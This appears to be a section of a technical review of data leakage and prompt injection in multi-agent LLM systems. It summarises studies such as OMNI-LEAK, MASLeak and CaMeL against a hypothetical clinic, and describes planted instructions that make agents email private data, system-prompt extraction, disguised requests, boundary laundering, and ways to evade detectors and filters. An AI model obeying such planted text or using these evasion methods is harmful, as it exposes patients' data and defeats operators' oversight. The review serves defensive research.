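Naik and colleagues compared four versions of the OMNI-LEAK system. The first was a database agent that answers users directly. The second put an orchestrator in front of it, the third added a notification agent that sends email, and the fourth added agents for reports and scheduling. The first two versions can't send email, so the planted text in those tests contained instructions to copy the private numbers into the public table. In the other two, the instructions were to email the numbers to the attacker.

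Comparing the lone database agent with the version that adds only an orchestrator is fair because the attacker has the same goal in both. The table gives the number of queries per leak as a range across the three database sizes.

| Model | Table name known, database agent alone | Table name known, with orchestrator | Table name unknown, database agent alone | Table name unknown, with orchestrator |
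|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-mini | 6 to 7 | 4 | 12 to 42 | 8 to 13 |
| gpt-4.1 | 10 to 12 | 8 to 10 | 167 to 250 | 42 to 63 |
| claude-sonnet-4 | 10 to 15 | 9 to 12 | No leaks | 78 to 500 |
| gemini-2.5-flash | 3 to 4 | 3 to 4 | 23 to 39 | 24 to 62 |
| o4-mini | 42 to 84 | 16 to 100 | 250 to no leaks | 225 to 500 |

Adding an orchestrator made gpt-4.1-mini, gpt-4.1 and claude-sonnet-4 easier to mislead at every database size. The change was small when the attacker knew the name of the private table. When the attacker didn't know it, gpt-4.1 leaked roughly three to five times as often, and claude-sonnet-4 went from no leaks to a few. Gemini-2.5-flash became slightly harder to mislead in that case. O4-mini became easier to mislead in some tests and harder in others, but it leaked so rarely that one extra leak could change its average from 500 queries per leak to 250.

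Naik and colleagues don't explain why an orchestrator helps the attacker. It may give the planted text a second chance. If the database agent reports a demand to copy the numbers instead of obeying it, the orchestrator may treat the report as an unfinished step and tell the agent to copy them.

The two larger systems also share an attacker goal, so they can show whether extra agents that play no part in the theft make a difference. They made little for gpt-4.1-mini, and gpt-4.1 showed no consistent direction. With gemini-2.5-flash and an unknown table name, the number of queries per leak rose from between 14 and 20 to between 33 and 46. (The paper's tables disagree about some other values for Gemini.)

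Claude-sonnet-4 leaked only in the two smaller systems. The planted text also changed between the two goals, so we can't conclude that adding a way to send email made the system safer.

Adding agents can also cause leaks without an attacker. Ogundoyin and Ikram ran the same 485 tasks in systems of two to ten agents and measured how often private data reached agents that existed only in the larger systems. This rate was zero by definition with two agents and rose as high as 52.2% in the larger systems. The total amount of leakage barely changed, so a tester who measured only the total would miss that the data was reaching more agents. Changing the framework while keeping the topology fixed changed leakage by a factor of about 150, so a result from one framework is a poor guide to another. When AgentLeak compared one agent with two, the two-agent system leaked less in its final answers but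 had many leaks in the messages between agents.

### What a safer arrangement costs

Removing agents or connections can make a system worse at its job. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared a single agent with four multi-agent arrangements on six benchmarks. Centrally coordinated agents did 80.8% better than a single agent on structured financial reasoning, while agents working independently did 70.0% worse than a single agent on planning tasks in which each step depends on the last. When a single agent already did a task well, the drawbacks of coordination tended to outweigh its benefits.

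How much removing connections hurts performance depends on whether the agents have to agree. In tests with 4 to 100 agents, *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* found that only fully connected systems reached consensus consistently. Agreement matters less when one agent combines the others' work. In *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, systems scored 54% to 56% on benchmarks of harmless tasks, whether the agents formed a star, a chain or a fully connected system.

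The table lists the choice for each of the four sources of leakage. The drawbacks it gives come from tests of other systems, so a developer should measure them in their own system rather than treat them as predictions.

| Source of leakage | Arrangement that helps | Evidence | Likely cost in task performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside user who reads the final answer | A tree instead of a chain or fully connected system | Attackers extracted 39% of system prompts in full from trees, against 73% from chains | Agents on separate branches can't build on each other's work, which may harm step-by-step tasks |
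| Compromised agent | Several connections between exposed agents and private data, with no shared memory | Llama's leak rate fell from 26% at one connection to 5% at three | Agents that must reach a common decision may fail to agree |
| Planted text | No route from agents that read outside text to both private data and a way out | An orchestrator alone made three of five models easier to mislead | The system can't do tasks that need the whole route |
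| Over-sharing without an attacker | Fewer agents | Larger systems passed private data to agents that the original task didn't involve | The system loses the benefit of specialised agents, which was large for financial reasoning |

The star layout is a reasonable compromise for the clinic. The clinic's requests rarely need the agents to agree, and the orchestrator already combines their answers. The clinic should first separate the agents' memories, because any of the four can currently read the records agent's notes. It should also run the orchestrator on its most attack-resistant model. The orchestrator reads patients' messages and connects directly to every other agent, so compromising it would do the most damage.

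## Protecting agents with instructions, filters and detectors

A developer can also protect a system without changing the connections between agents, for example by adding a warning to each agent's prompt, a filter on its answers, or software that looks for signs of an attack. Most of these protections come from work on single models. In a multi-agent system, their effect depends heavily on which agents and channels they cover.

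### Warnings, reminders and delimiters

Wang and colleagues tested three defences that change the text an agent reads. The first adds a warning to the agent's instructions that malicious users may try to change its task, and tells the agent to carry on regardless. The second adds a reminder of the original task after the input, so that the attacker's text isn't the last thing the agent reads. The third encloses the input in delimiters, such as triple quotation marks or XML tags, to mark it as data.

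The team ran MASLeak with each defence on every agent, and again with the defence on only the first agent. The table uses the same extraction score as the comparison of topologies.

| Defence | Extraction score, every agent protected | Extraction score, first agent protected | System prompts extracted in full, every agent protected | System prompts extracted in full, first agent protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
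| None | 0.743 | 0.743 | 62% | 62% |
| Warning | 0.454 | 0.640 | 29% | 46% |
| Reminder | 0.481 | 0.651 | 31% | 46% |
| Delimiters | 0.498 | 0.682 | 28% | 48% |

Even with every agent protected, the attack copied more than a quarter of the system prompts in full. The warning scored lowest mainly because it was better at hiding the tools, the number of agents and the connections between them. On the four measures that compare the text of prompts and task instructions, the three defences average 0.41, 0.42 and 0.40, so a developer who mainly wants to protect that text has little reason to prefer one over the others. A standard refusal prompt, which the team tested separately, was much less effective and lowered the score only to 0.704.

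All these defences rely on the model giving more weight to the developer's words than to the attacker's, but Yang and colleagues' attention measurements suggest that it often doesn't. Delimiters are also weak against MASLeak because an agent that treats the query purely as data may still copy it, since passing on data is part of its normal work.

The team didn't adapt the attack to the defences, so the scores apply to an attacker who doesn't know about the defences. The tests also seem to have used only GPT-4o-mini, the team's default for smaller experiments, so the results may differ on other models.

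### Why one alert agent can stop a chain attack

Wang and colleagues say the successful defences work because MASLeak's query spreads from agent to agent. If the review agent in the clinic's complaints chain ignores the form and writes its usual report, the request never reaches the writing agent. The intake agent's stolen entry is also lost, because it could reach the final answer only through the review agent.

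A modest defence can therefore have a large effect if every agent has it. If the form has a 95% chance of passing each hand-over, it has a 77% chance of passing all five in a six-agent chain (0.95⁵). If a defence on every agent lowers the chance at each hand-over to 75%, the overall chance falls to 24% (0.75⁵). Protecting only the first agent would lower the overall chance to 61% (0.75 × 0.95⁴).

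The measured reductions were smaller than this example suggests. The tests probably included star and random topologies as well as chains, where an entry may reach the final answer by another route. Agents running on the same model also tend to fall for the same queries, so protecting more of them adds less than the multiplication implies. Wang and colleagues propose finding and protecting only the critical agents, but leave this to future work. The last agent in a chain would be a reasonable place to start, since it sees the form with every other agent's entries filled in and may recognise it more easily.

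An agent that is good at spotting attacks offers less protection if the text it receives no longer looks like one. In the OMNI-LEAK tests, a robust orchestrator forwarded private numbers because a weaker database agent had already reworded the planted instruction.

### Security guidelines for every agent

Roshan and Nagesh (2026), in *Securing Multi-Agent Systems*, report a Google study in which they added about 500 tokens of explicit security guidelines to all the sub-agents of a coding assistant and compared the result with an unprotected version.

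| Type of attack | Failures without guidelines | Failures with guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Single-turn (more than 150 scenarios) | 19.48% | 2.60% |
| Multi-turn (32 scenarios) | 75.00% | 46.88% |

The single-turn percentages are consistent with 154 scenarios, with 30 failures without the guidelines and four with them. Multi-turn failures fell from 24 to 15. Because there were so few multi-turn scenarios, the true multi-turn failure rate with guidelines could plausibly be between about 31% and 64%.

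The remaining failures came increasingly from what Roshan and Nagesh call "Functional Wrappers", in which the attacker disguises a harmful request as the agent's ordinary work. In the clinic, a patient who asks for the billing agent's instructions would probably be refused, but might have more success asking the agent to help draft a guide to refunds, with an example for each rule. A guideline against such requests is hard to write because it would also block legitimate ones. Roshan and Nagesh recommend checking what the agents do, and why, as they run, instead of relying on fixed filters.

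The paper also found that getting past the guidelines took more effort and more turns. Its abstract combines prompt injection and tool misuse in a single failure rate and doesn't count leaked instructions or data separately, so the drop from 19.48% to 2.60% isn't evidence of an equal drop in leaks.

Tests of leakage itself gave weaker results. In El Yagoubi and colleagues' AgentLeak tests, a privacy prompt lowered leaks in final answers from 48% to 19% of runs, but leaks in internal channels only from 31% to 29%. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) describes a test of four models in which six data-handling rules in the prompt reduced failures only from 63.3% to 57.6%. Private data that should have stayed out of the agent's context entered it in 52.1% of cases with the rules and 55.1% without them.

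A prompt rule can't stop a tool from returning a complete patient file when the agent asks for one date, because the agent already has the file by the time it applies the rule. Models can also leak content they recognise as sensitive. Ogundoyin and Ikram cite a study, PrivacyChecker, in which models recognised sensitive content correctly 98% of the time but leaked it in about a third of interactions.

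### Filters on the final answer

El Yagoubi and colleagues compared five defences on AgentLeak tasks that involved no attacker. They chose tasks that tend to cause disclosure, so the baseline disclosure rates differ from those in their main test.

| Defence | How it works | Final answer leaked | Internal channels leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 48% | 31% |
| Privacy prompt | Adds privacy rules to the instructions | 19% | 29% |
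| Role separation | Limits agents to separate roles | 22% | 28% |
| Output sanitiser | Removes private data from the answer | 1% | 31% |
| LlamaGuard | Meta's classifier for unsafe inputs and outputs | 6% | 30% |
| PromptGuard | Meta's classifier for prompt injection | 8% | 29% |

The output sanitiser removed nearly all leaks from the answers but none from the internal channels, because it checks only the text sent to the user. A test that checked only the answers would rate it 98% effective. By the time the clinic's orchestrator writes its two sentences to the patient, the surgeon's letter has already reached the scheduling agent, the shared memory and the logs. LlamaGuard and PromptGuard also protect the system's outer boundary by default.

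The paper doesn't give the share of tasks completed under each of these defences. A filter that blocked every answer would have a leak rate of zero, so the sanitiser may have reached 1% by preventing many tasks from being completed, or almost none. PromptGuard's result is especially hard to interpret, since it looks for injections and these tasks contained none. It may have blocked many harmless answers. El Yagoubi and colleagues also list NeMo Guardrails and Lakera Guard, two other commercial or open-source filters, among the defences they tested, but the paper gives no results for either.

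### Filters on the messages between agents

The same team's filter masks unlisted private fields in messages and shared memory, and it did much better on internal channels. On 120 tasks in CrewAI and LangChain, it cut internal leakage from 31.5% to 2.4% but hardly changed leakage outside the system (8.2% and 8.1%).

The filter also lowered the share of completed tasks by 4.7 percentage points (confidence interval 1.2 to 8.2). In a separate test on 50 tasks, the team blocked all sharing of sensitive data between agents, and only 35% to 65% of tasks succeeded. A clinic might accept the smaller loss to protect its medical records, but it could hardly use a system that fails a third or more of its tasks.

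AgentLeak supplied the filter with a complete list of each task's private values and permitted fields, which a real filter would lack. The clinic could search messages for the names and insurance numbers in its own database, but "wound check" would be harder to find because it can be worded in many ways. Two thirds of the 120 tasks included an attack, but none targeted the filter.

Ogundoyin and Ikram tested different message filters and measured how often private values remained readable to agents without permission to see them. The rate was 96.7% with no filter and 35.5% with Presidio, an open-source tool that finds and removes personal data. Redacting everything sensitive, whoever the recipient, reduced it to 28.3%, but agents then received only 20.5% of the private values they were allowed to have.

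Their own filter, which also considers the recipient, left 29.3%. In 95.5% of those cases, the detector hadn't recognised the private value. A developer with such a filter would therefore gain more from a better detector than from better rules about who may receive what. These tests had no attacker, and an agent that deliberately disguised the data would probably get more past the filter.

Filters for personal data do little to protect the developer's configuration, because a stolen system prompt contains no diagnosis or card number and looks much like ordinary text about the agent's work.

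### Detecting the attack

Wang and colleagues also tested two detectors that look for signs of a successful injection. Known-answer detection adds an instruction to an agent's response, such as to repeat a fixed phrase and ignore the remaining text. If the model doesn't produce the phrase, the detector flags the response, because the model presumably followed another instruction in the text. It caught 26.6% of attacks and wrongly flagged 4.7% of normal responses.

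This detector probably works best against attacks that order the model to drop its other instructions. MASLeak instead asks the agent to fill in and copy a form, which the agent can do while still repeating a phrase.

The detector caught 18.2% of attacks when it checked only the first agent. If detectors on different agents made independent errors, checking every agent would have caught between 45% and 70% of attacks on systems of three to six agents (1 − 0.818³ and 1 − 0.818⁶). The actual result was much lower, which suggests that the detectors missed the same attacks. The paper describes the test as covering every agent but also mentions picking one agent at random from each system, so it is unclear how many agents the team checked.

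Perplexity detection measures how surprising a text is to a language model, on the assumption that an injection makes the text less natural. It reached an AUC of 0.71, meaning that a randomly chosen attack response scored as more surprising than a randomly chosen normal one 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. MASLeak's form is readable and resembles the agents' normal work, so it has few unusual features to detect. The paper names cl100k_base as the model behind the calculation, but this is a tokeniser, which splits text into tokens and can't estimate their probabilities. Another model must have estimated them, and anyone repeating the test with a different one might get a different result.

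Protecting every agent increased the average response time 2.1 times. The team reports only one figure for all the defences together, but detectors that need additional model calls probably caused most of the delay, because an extra sentence in a prompt takes little time to process. The team also cites an earlier study of single models that found a loss of more than 20% in normal performance. It says its own observations agree, but it didn't publish measurements. As with the instruction defences, the attacker didn't try to evade either detector.

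### Planted marker strings

The unique strings that testers plant in prompts and invented records can also stay in the live system permanently to detect leaks. Ordinary software searches for them where they shouldn't appear, which takes little computing power.

Chauhan and Revankar (2026), in *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, studied fake credentials, known as honeytokens, that look like real passwords or access keys. They estimate the chance that a theft triggers the alarm as

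P(alarm) = k / (m + k) × (1 − β)

where m is the number of real credentials the model can see, k the number of fakes, and β the chance that the search misses a leaked fake. With one real key, four fakes and β = 0.1, the chance is 72% (0.8 × 0.9).

The formula assumes that the attacker picks one credential at random. If the billing agent's prompt shows which key belongs to the payment system, the attacker takes that one, and the chance of picking a fake falls to zero. The fakes also have to look real, because an unusual prefix or length would give them away. In Chauhan and Revankar's prototype, the software that runs the tools keeps the real credentials, and the model is given only fakes. That makes m zero, so any credential the attacker extracts from the model's text is a fake.

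In a small test, the search found every leaked honeytoken and raised no false alarms. Searches for exact text are much weaker when the attacker asks the model to encode the secret, reverse it or reveal one character at a time. On a separate set of prompts, a simple text search had an AUC of 0.73. A detector that reads the model's internal activity had an AUC of 0.998, but developers who use a commercial model through an interface can't see that activity. Chauhan and Revankar call their figures controlled laboratory results.

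They also built a monitor that adds up small leaks over a conversation. It caught attacks that checks on single turns missed, though they tested it on only 50 synthetic conversations. All the tests used single agents and prompts written in advance, and none covered credentials in tool inputs. In the clinic, a key hidden in a claim to the insurer would therefore need a separate search.

Marker strings in system prompts should work fairly well against MASLeak, which tries to copy text word for word. If each of the clinic's prompts contained one, a simple search of the messages could reveal the attack at the second agent. Wang and colleagues didn't test this, and an attacker who learned of the search could ask for a paraphrase. Unit 42's agents on Bedrock described their instructions in their own words, so a marker probably wouldn't have appeared. AgentLeak's exact markers likewise found only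 8% of leaks of private data.

Testers can also put a marker in the attack text instead of the secret. In *Kill-Chain Canaries*, Wang and Zhang (2026) did this in 950 runs and tracked the marker through four stages, from an agent's first exposure to the text until an agent carried out the instruction. A tester can then see which agent stopped an attack or failed to, but still has to check separately what data leaked, because the method measures injection.

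### Monitoring the messages for unusual behaviour

Paul and Nandy tested a monitor that learns the normal pattern of messages between agents and flags departures from it before they reach the orchestrator. It detected 84% of cascading injections, which spread by manipulating the orchestrator. Their published summary gives no false-alarm rate, so it is hard to judge how much work the monitor's alerts would create for reviewers.

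The team combined the monitor with three other measures. Signing each message to record where it came from reduced successful injections between agents by 91%. Cleaning the text that passes between agents and tools reduced indirect injections by 78%, and limiting each agent to the tools its role needs eliminated the routes by which agents gained extra privileges. Together, the four measures lowered the overall success rate of injections from 31.2% to 4.2%.

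These results count injections, but a system can leak without any, and agents in AgentLeak normally over-share even when there is no attack. A monitor trained on such a system would learn to treat sending the surgeon's whole letter to the scheduling agent as ordinary. Signatures have a similar limit, because a message from the clinic's records agent still carries a valid signature when planted text has misled the agent.

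Ogundoyin and Ikram describe another monitor, Sentinel, which watches a conversation shared by several agents and isolates messages that break the rules. They consider it a proof of concept because its tests don't measure how much it interferes with useful work. Of the message checks described here, only the filters from El Yagoubi and colleagues and from Ogundoyin and Ikram were tested for their effect on leaked data, and neither test included an attacker who tried to evade them.

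### Attackers who adapt

Real attackers can change their approach when a defence blocks them. In tests on 20 tasks in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, an attacker that adjusted to the agents' responses caused failures in 173 of 231 runs (74.9%) when the only protection was rules in the prompt. When a control outside the model enforced the rules on its tools, the same attacker succeeded in two of 227 runs (0.9%).

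Paul and Nandy report that adaptive attackers succeed more than 85% of the time against single defences. They don't report how often such attackers succeed against their four measures combined, so the 4.2% may be too low for a determined attacker.

Repeated attempts would also be likely to get past the guidelines in Google's study. If each new wording had an independent 2.6% chance of success, an attacker who tried 50 would succeed at least once about 73% of the time (1 − 0.974⁵⁰). A tester should therefore try a new wording after each refusal and know what the defences are.

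Weak detectors are also more useful when an attack takes several queries. MASLeak took 8.7 queries on average to collect a configuration. If a detector catches 26.6% of attack queries and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one of ten attack queries about 95% of the time. At the measured false alarm rate of 4.7%, a patient who sends ten ordinary requests would have a 38% chance of at least one false alarm, so the clinic couldn't block accounts after one alarm. Blocking after three alarms in ten requests would stop about 52% of attackers and 1% of patients. The detector's errors are probably not independent, and an attacker could spread the queries over several accounts, so the clinic would need to measure these rates on its own traffic before choosing a limit.

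## Giving each agent less to reveal

Warnings and detectors leave a secret with an agent and try to stop the agent from revealing it. A designer can also build the system so that the agent never receives the secret or has no way to send it out. It then matters much less whether an attack fools the model. The clinic's designer would first remove the secrets that no agent needs, then shorten the messages between agents, and then add controls that track private data through the system.

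### Moving keys and rules into ordinary code

The billing agent's prompt contains the payment system's key, which no agent needs. The designer can store the key in the payment software and give the agent a function that takes an invoice number and an amount. The software adds the key when it contacts the payment service. The agent then cannot reveal the key, however a request is worded, and the key no longer appears in the agent's messages or logs.

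Some of the refund rules can also move into the software. It can pay refunds below fifty euros and send larger ones to a person, so the agent's prompt need only say that it may request refunds. A fraudster could still find a limit between 1 and 1,000 euros in about ten requests by halving the range each time (2¹⁰ = 1,024). The software should also cap the total refunds per patient, which makes the limit less useful to know.

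Access rules can move into the database in the same way, as long as each session has only the rights of the person who logged in.

This step protects keys and access rules from outside users, planted text and compromised agents, and it stops agents from over-sharing them. But a misled billing agent can still call the refund function, so an attacker may be able to use the key without stealing it.

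The agent's role and working instructions stay in the prompt. When Costa, Köpf and colleagues analyse an agent's security in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), they assume that system prompts and tool descriptions are public. The clinic's designer could do the same and ask what a stranger would gain from reading each prompt. Moving valuable logic into private functions, which MASLeak can't rebuild, also makes the system harder to copy.

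### Replacing free text with fixed fields

The records agent returned the surgeon's whole letter because it could write anything in its reply. A schema limits a reply to a fixed list of fields and the values each may hold. The table compares a free-text reply with one that follows a schema, for a question about the length of a visit.

| | Free text | Schema |
|---|---|---|
| Request | "How long will the follow-up take, and is there anything scheduling should know?" | Patient reference, visit length wanted |
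| Possible replies | A number, a sentence about the wound check, or the whole letter | 20, 40, 60 or 80 minutes |
| Who decides what to include | The model, afresh each time | The designer, in advance |
| Instruction planted in the letter | May travel with the reply | No field can hold it |

Ordinary software has to check each message and reject anything outside the schema. Asking a model to follow the schema isn't enough, because an attacker may persuade it to write something else.

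The protection depends on how much information each field can carry. Costa and colleagues rank a yes-or-no answer below a choice from a list, and a choice from a list below free text. A visit-length field with four possible values carries two bits per reply. A compromised records agent could use it as a code to reveal one diagnosis out of 1,000, which takes about ten bits, in five replies. The software can limit the number of replies per visit. Adding a free-text "notes" field would remove most of the protection.

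Restrictions on private data need their own field, such as "insurer may be told: no". Wang, Goyal and colleagues found that summaries often kept a sensitive fact but dropped the restriction on sharing it. Software can read a separate field and enforce the restriction even if no model has it in context.

### Testing schemas against a hostile agent

*Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* by Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues has the most detailed test of this approach. A user's assistant negotiates with an outside company's agent about travel, property or insurance, much as the clinic's billing agent deals with the insurer's claims service. The outside agent tries to extract private data or manipulate the assistant.

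The system puts a firewall on each side of the assistant. On the incoming side, a model converts the outside agent's message into fields, and ordinary software then deletes any field or value that the schema doesn't allow. The software also replaces names with labels, so a hotel whose name is a malicious instruction reaches the assistant as "hotel_3".

A second model makes the user's data less precise before the assistant receives it. A home address becomes "the Paris area" and an exact age becomes "adult". This model receives neither the outside agent's messages nor the assistant's questions, so an attacker can't manipulate it into giving more detail.

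The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded when GPT-5 planned trips.

| Protection | Attacks on private data | Attempts to manipulate the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.5% | 55.3% |
| Less precise data only | 29.3% | 30.8% |
| Schema only | 20.7% | 1.1% |
| Both | 7.8% | 3.3% |

The difference between 1.1% and 3.3% is probably one successful attack versus three, so it doesn't suggest that the second firewall did harm. Averaged over the three subjects, the two firewalls together reduced the success rate of attacks on GPT-5 from 84.7% to 10.2% for private data and from 60.4% to 3.4% for manipulation. Claude Sonnet 4 still leaked private data in 16.8% of attacks, down from 72.9%.

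The assistants mostly did their work as well as before. In the travel tests on private data, a judge model's rating of GPT-5's plans rose from 8.07 to 8.42, but the share of required sub-goals that Gemini 2.5 Pro covered fell from 90.5% to 86.7%. The team suggests that cleaner information helps the assistant concentrate.

A simpler form of data minimisation worked much worse. The team adapted an earlier defence, AirGapAgent, which passes each item in full if it is relevant to the task and otherwise blocks it. On the same attacks, private data leaked 67.3% of the time with this method and 5.5% with the two firewalls. The leaks came from relevant items, which the assistant received in full and gave away in ordinary conversation. The clinic's schemas should therefore use the levels of detail already listed in its inventory.

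An earlier version of the system had a third firewall, which checked each proposed action. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), that version reduced leaks of private data from 70% to under 2%, and attacks that deleted calendar entries from 45% to 0%. The newer tests are broader, so they give a better idea of what to expect.

Writing schemas takes work. The team had a model derive them from recorded conversations, and the schemas had 112 to 217 fields, depending on the subject. The clinic could draft its own schemas from the messages it recorded for the inventory, then have staff correct the drafts. In a small test, rules derived from a quarter of the conversations still stopped 23 of 24 attacks.

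### What gets through permitted fields

Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues examined every remaining failure. In most of the privacy failures, the assistant shared the right kind of information in too much detail, such as an exact amount where a range would have been enough. In others, a permitted field such as "recent claim history" contained free text copied from the user's records, which included private details. The clinic's calendar has the same weakness if its "reason for visit" field accepts free text.

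Several vague fields can also identify a person when combined. A region, a rare allergy and a list of unavailable dates may fit only one patient. The firewalls treat each field separately, so combined fields need the same tests as other combinations of harmless facts.

About three quarters of the remaining manipulation failures were sales pitches. The outside agent offered a real product in valid fields, and the assistant accepted something the user hadn't asked for. An outside agent can also fill valid fields with false prices or ratings.

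Within the clinic, schemas would prevent most over-sharing and stop planted text from spreading between agents. They would also disrupt MASLeak, because a visit-length field can't hold a copied form. A compromised agent would receive only the fields meant for it, but it could still misuse those. The published tests cover only messages between one assistant and one outside agent, so the clinic would have to measure the effect among its own four agents.

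### Summarising and filtering the text that remains

Some hand-overs need free text. In the clinic's complaints chain, the writing agent has to know what the patient is unhappy about, and no list of fields would cover every complaint. The designer can still have the text processed before it reaches the writing agent.

Wang and colleagues tested MASLeak with two kinds of processing between the agents. One summarised messages above a certain length, and the other removed responses that didn't match predefined content. The tests apparently ran on GPT-4o-mini.

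| Processing | System prompts, similarity | System prompts extracted in full | Task instructions, similarity | Task instructions extracted in full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.755 | 62% | 0.821 | 73% |
| Summaries | 0.662 | 55% | 0.492 | 43% |
| Filtering | 0.678 | 57% | 0.517 | 47% |

Both methods protected task instructions much better than they protected system prompts. The paper doesn't explain the difference. A summary may tend to keep an agent's role and shorten its list of steps, but this is a guess.

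The share of complete copies is surprisingly high, since a real summary would rarely preserve a whole prompt word for word. Probably either many messages were too short to trigger the summariser, or the summariser copied the attacker's form along with its contents. A designer who relies on summaries should therefore summarise short messages too, and check in the logs that the summaries are shorter than the originals.

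Wang and colleagues warn that this processing can remove useful information, but they don't report how much it harmed the systems' normal work. They also didn't adapt the attack to it. An attacker could ask for one sentence of the prompt at a time, which leaves little to shorten.

Summaries and filters thus slow down an outside user who wants the configuration. They do little to protect private data, because a good summary of the surgeon's letter would still mention the wound check. An attacker's agent can ignore an instruction to summarise, so the summarising and filtering have to happen outside the agents.

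### Rules that follow the data

Access control determines whether an agent may open a table, but not where the contents go next. In OMNI-LEAK, access control worked as designed, since the session belonged to a manager with permission to see the private numbers. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) recommends giving each agent only the access it needs and adding information-flow control, which labels data and checks the labels as the data moves.

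Costa and colleagues use two labels. One lists the people who may read the data, and the other says whether its source is trusted. When an agent combines two pieces of data, x and y, the result gets the stricter version of each label:

readers(x with y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

trusted(x with y) = trusted(x) and trusted(y)

Suppose the doctor and the patient may read the surgeon's letter, and the patient and the billing clerk may read the invoice. Then only the patient may read a message based on both documents.

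Ordinary software checks two rules before an agent uses a tool:

1. An agent may take a consequential action, such as changing a record, only if no untrusted text could have influenced it.
2. An agent may send data through a channel only if everyone who can read that channel may read the data.

In OMNI-LEAK, the first rule would stop the email because the database agent had read a planted row, but only if the company had marked that column as untrusted. The second rule would stop it even without that marking, because the attacker isn't permitted to read the private numbers. The second rule would also prevent an agent from copying the numbers into the public table.

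These rules limit what planted text can do and keep over-shared data from reaching unauthorised people. They still work when an agent is compromised, provided the software that checks them runs outside that agent. But they also block a lot of legitimate work. For example, referral letters come from outside the clinic, so after reading one, the records agent could not take any consequential action for the rest of the conversation.

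### FIDES and CaMeL

FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, reduces this problem by giving the model that plans the work a placeholder instead of the untrusted text. When the plan depends on what the text contains, a second model without tools reads the text and answers in a restricted form, such as yes or no. The records agent could check whether a letter asks for an appointment without reading the letter, and a yes or no is very unlikely to carry an instruction.

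CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, fixes the plan earlier. A planning model writes a complete program from the user's request before seeing any data. A second model processes the untrusted text, and an interpreter runs the program while tracking where each value came from. Planted text may affect which branches run, but it can't add a step.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a collection of 97 tasks and 36 attack goals in four simulated workplaces. The table gives results for GPT-4o. The attack counts exclude cases that the benchmark wrongly scored as successes, and the completion rates come from runs without attacks.

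| Agent | Successful attacks | Office tasks completed | Travel | Banking | Slack messaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 152 | 75% | 70% | 99% | 93% |
| Same agent, with label rules | 0 | 37% | 73% | 38% | 20% |
| FIDES, with label rules | 0 | 59% | 41% | 53% | 48% |

The label rules stopped every attack with or without FIDES. With the rules off, 21 attacks got past FIDES because the planning model could still open the hidden text.

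The simple averages of the four completion rates are 84% for the unprotected basic agent, 42% for the basic agent with rules and 50% for FIDES with rules. Costa and colleagues call the loss modest, which is hard to reconcile with a fall from 84% to 50%. Their results with o1, a model that reasons before it answers, are better. FIDES's lead over the basic agent with rules grew from 8 points to 16, and with the rules off, FIDES did only 6.3% worse than the unprotected basic agent. Some losses are unavoidable because many of the banking tasks ask the agent to follow instructions in a file, which the rules forbid.

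*Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) reports that CaMeL completes 67% of tasks on AgentDojo. This figure is only a rough guide, because Tallam and Miller work for a security company and their reference for CaMeL points to an unrelated paper. They also note that CaMeL needs two models, which adds cost and delay, and a separate policy for each tool, which someone has to maintain.

### When protected agents pass text to each other

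FIDES and CaMeL protect single agents. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) asked whether a system is safe if every agent in it runs CaMeL. When they repeated OMNI-LEAK with GPT-5.2 and CaMeL on each agent, none of five attempts succeeded. That result is consistent with a true success rate of up to 45%, but the design gives a better reason to expect safety, because the database agent plans its queries before it reads the planted row, so the row can't add a query to the private table.

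A different attack succeeded. A user asked the system to send Julie a summary of all job applicants on Slack, and one database entry contained an instruction to email the data to an outside address. The database agent and the orchestrator correctly treated the entry as untrusted data. The orchestrator then put the summary into its message to the notification agent, which treats every message from the orchestrator as a request from its user. The notification agent's planning model therefore read the planted instruction as trusted text and added the email to its program.

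Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. The private data came from a query the user had asked for, so the attacker needed to mislead only the last agent. The clinic would have the same problem if the orchestrator pasted the insurer's reply into a request to the records agent.

Multi-CaMeL splits each message into instructions, which may come only from trusted text, and data, which the receiving agent's planning model can pass on but can't read. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without protection, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The gap between the last two is small, probably because few of the benchmark's attacks exploit the hand-over between agents. Multi-CaMeL reduced the number of completed tasks, though the loss was modest for the strongest of the five models.

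These tests used no rules about who may read which data. They show that planted text couldn't change the agents' plans, but they didn't measure how well the system would protect private data within a legitimate plan. *SafeFlow* (2026) addresses this by carrying labels along with data through messages and memory reads. It can block sensitive data from leaving unless the task needs the release and the recipient is authorised, which combines AgentLeak's test with Ogundoyin and Ikram's.

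Labels work poorly in open conversations with outside agents. Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues argue that CaMeL and FIDES assume the user's request determines the steps in advance, whereas the steps in a negotiation depend on what the other side says. The clinic could therefore use labels among its own agents and a schema when dealing with the insurer.

### What the labels miss

In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found two gaps in CaMeL's tracking. The first is that CaMeL updates a variable's label only when a program changes the variable, so skipping a change can reveal private data. Suppose a program sets a public variable to "cancer" and changes it to "no cancer" if the surgeon's letter doesn't mention the disease. For a patient with cancer, the program never makes the change, so the diagnosis remains marked as public and can leave the system.

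The second gap is in the software that restarts a program after a failure. If a rule blocks an action only when a secret has a certain value, each attempt reveals the answer to one yes-or-no question about the secret. Since CaMeL doesn't track the restarts, an attacker could ask a different question each time. About 30 answers would be enough to identify a nine-digit insurance number, because there are a billion possible numbers and 2³⁰ is just over a billion.

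Both gaps are hard to exploit in a single agent because they require a program that leaks in this way, and CaMeL's planning model writes its programs without reading untrusted text. In a multi-agent system, boundary laundering could give an attacker enough influence over the program to exploit them.

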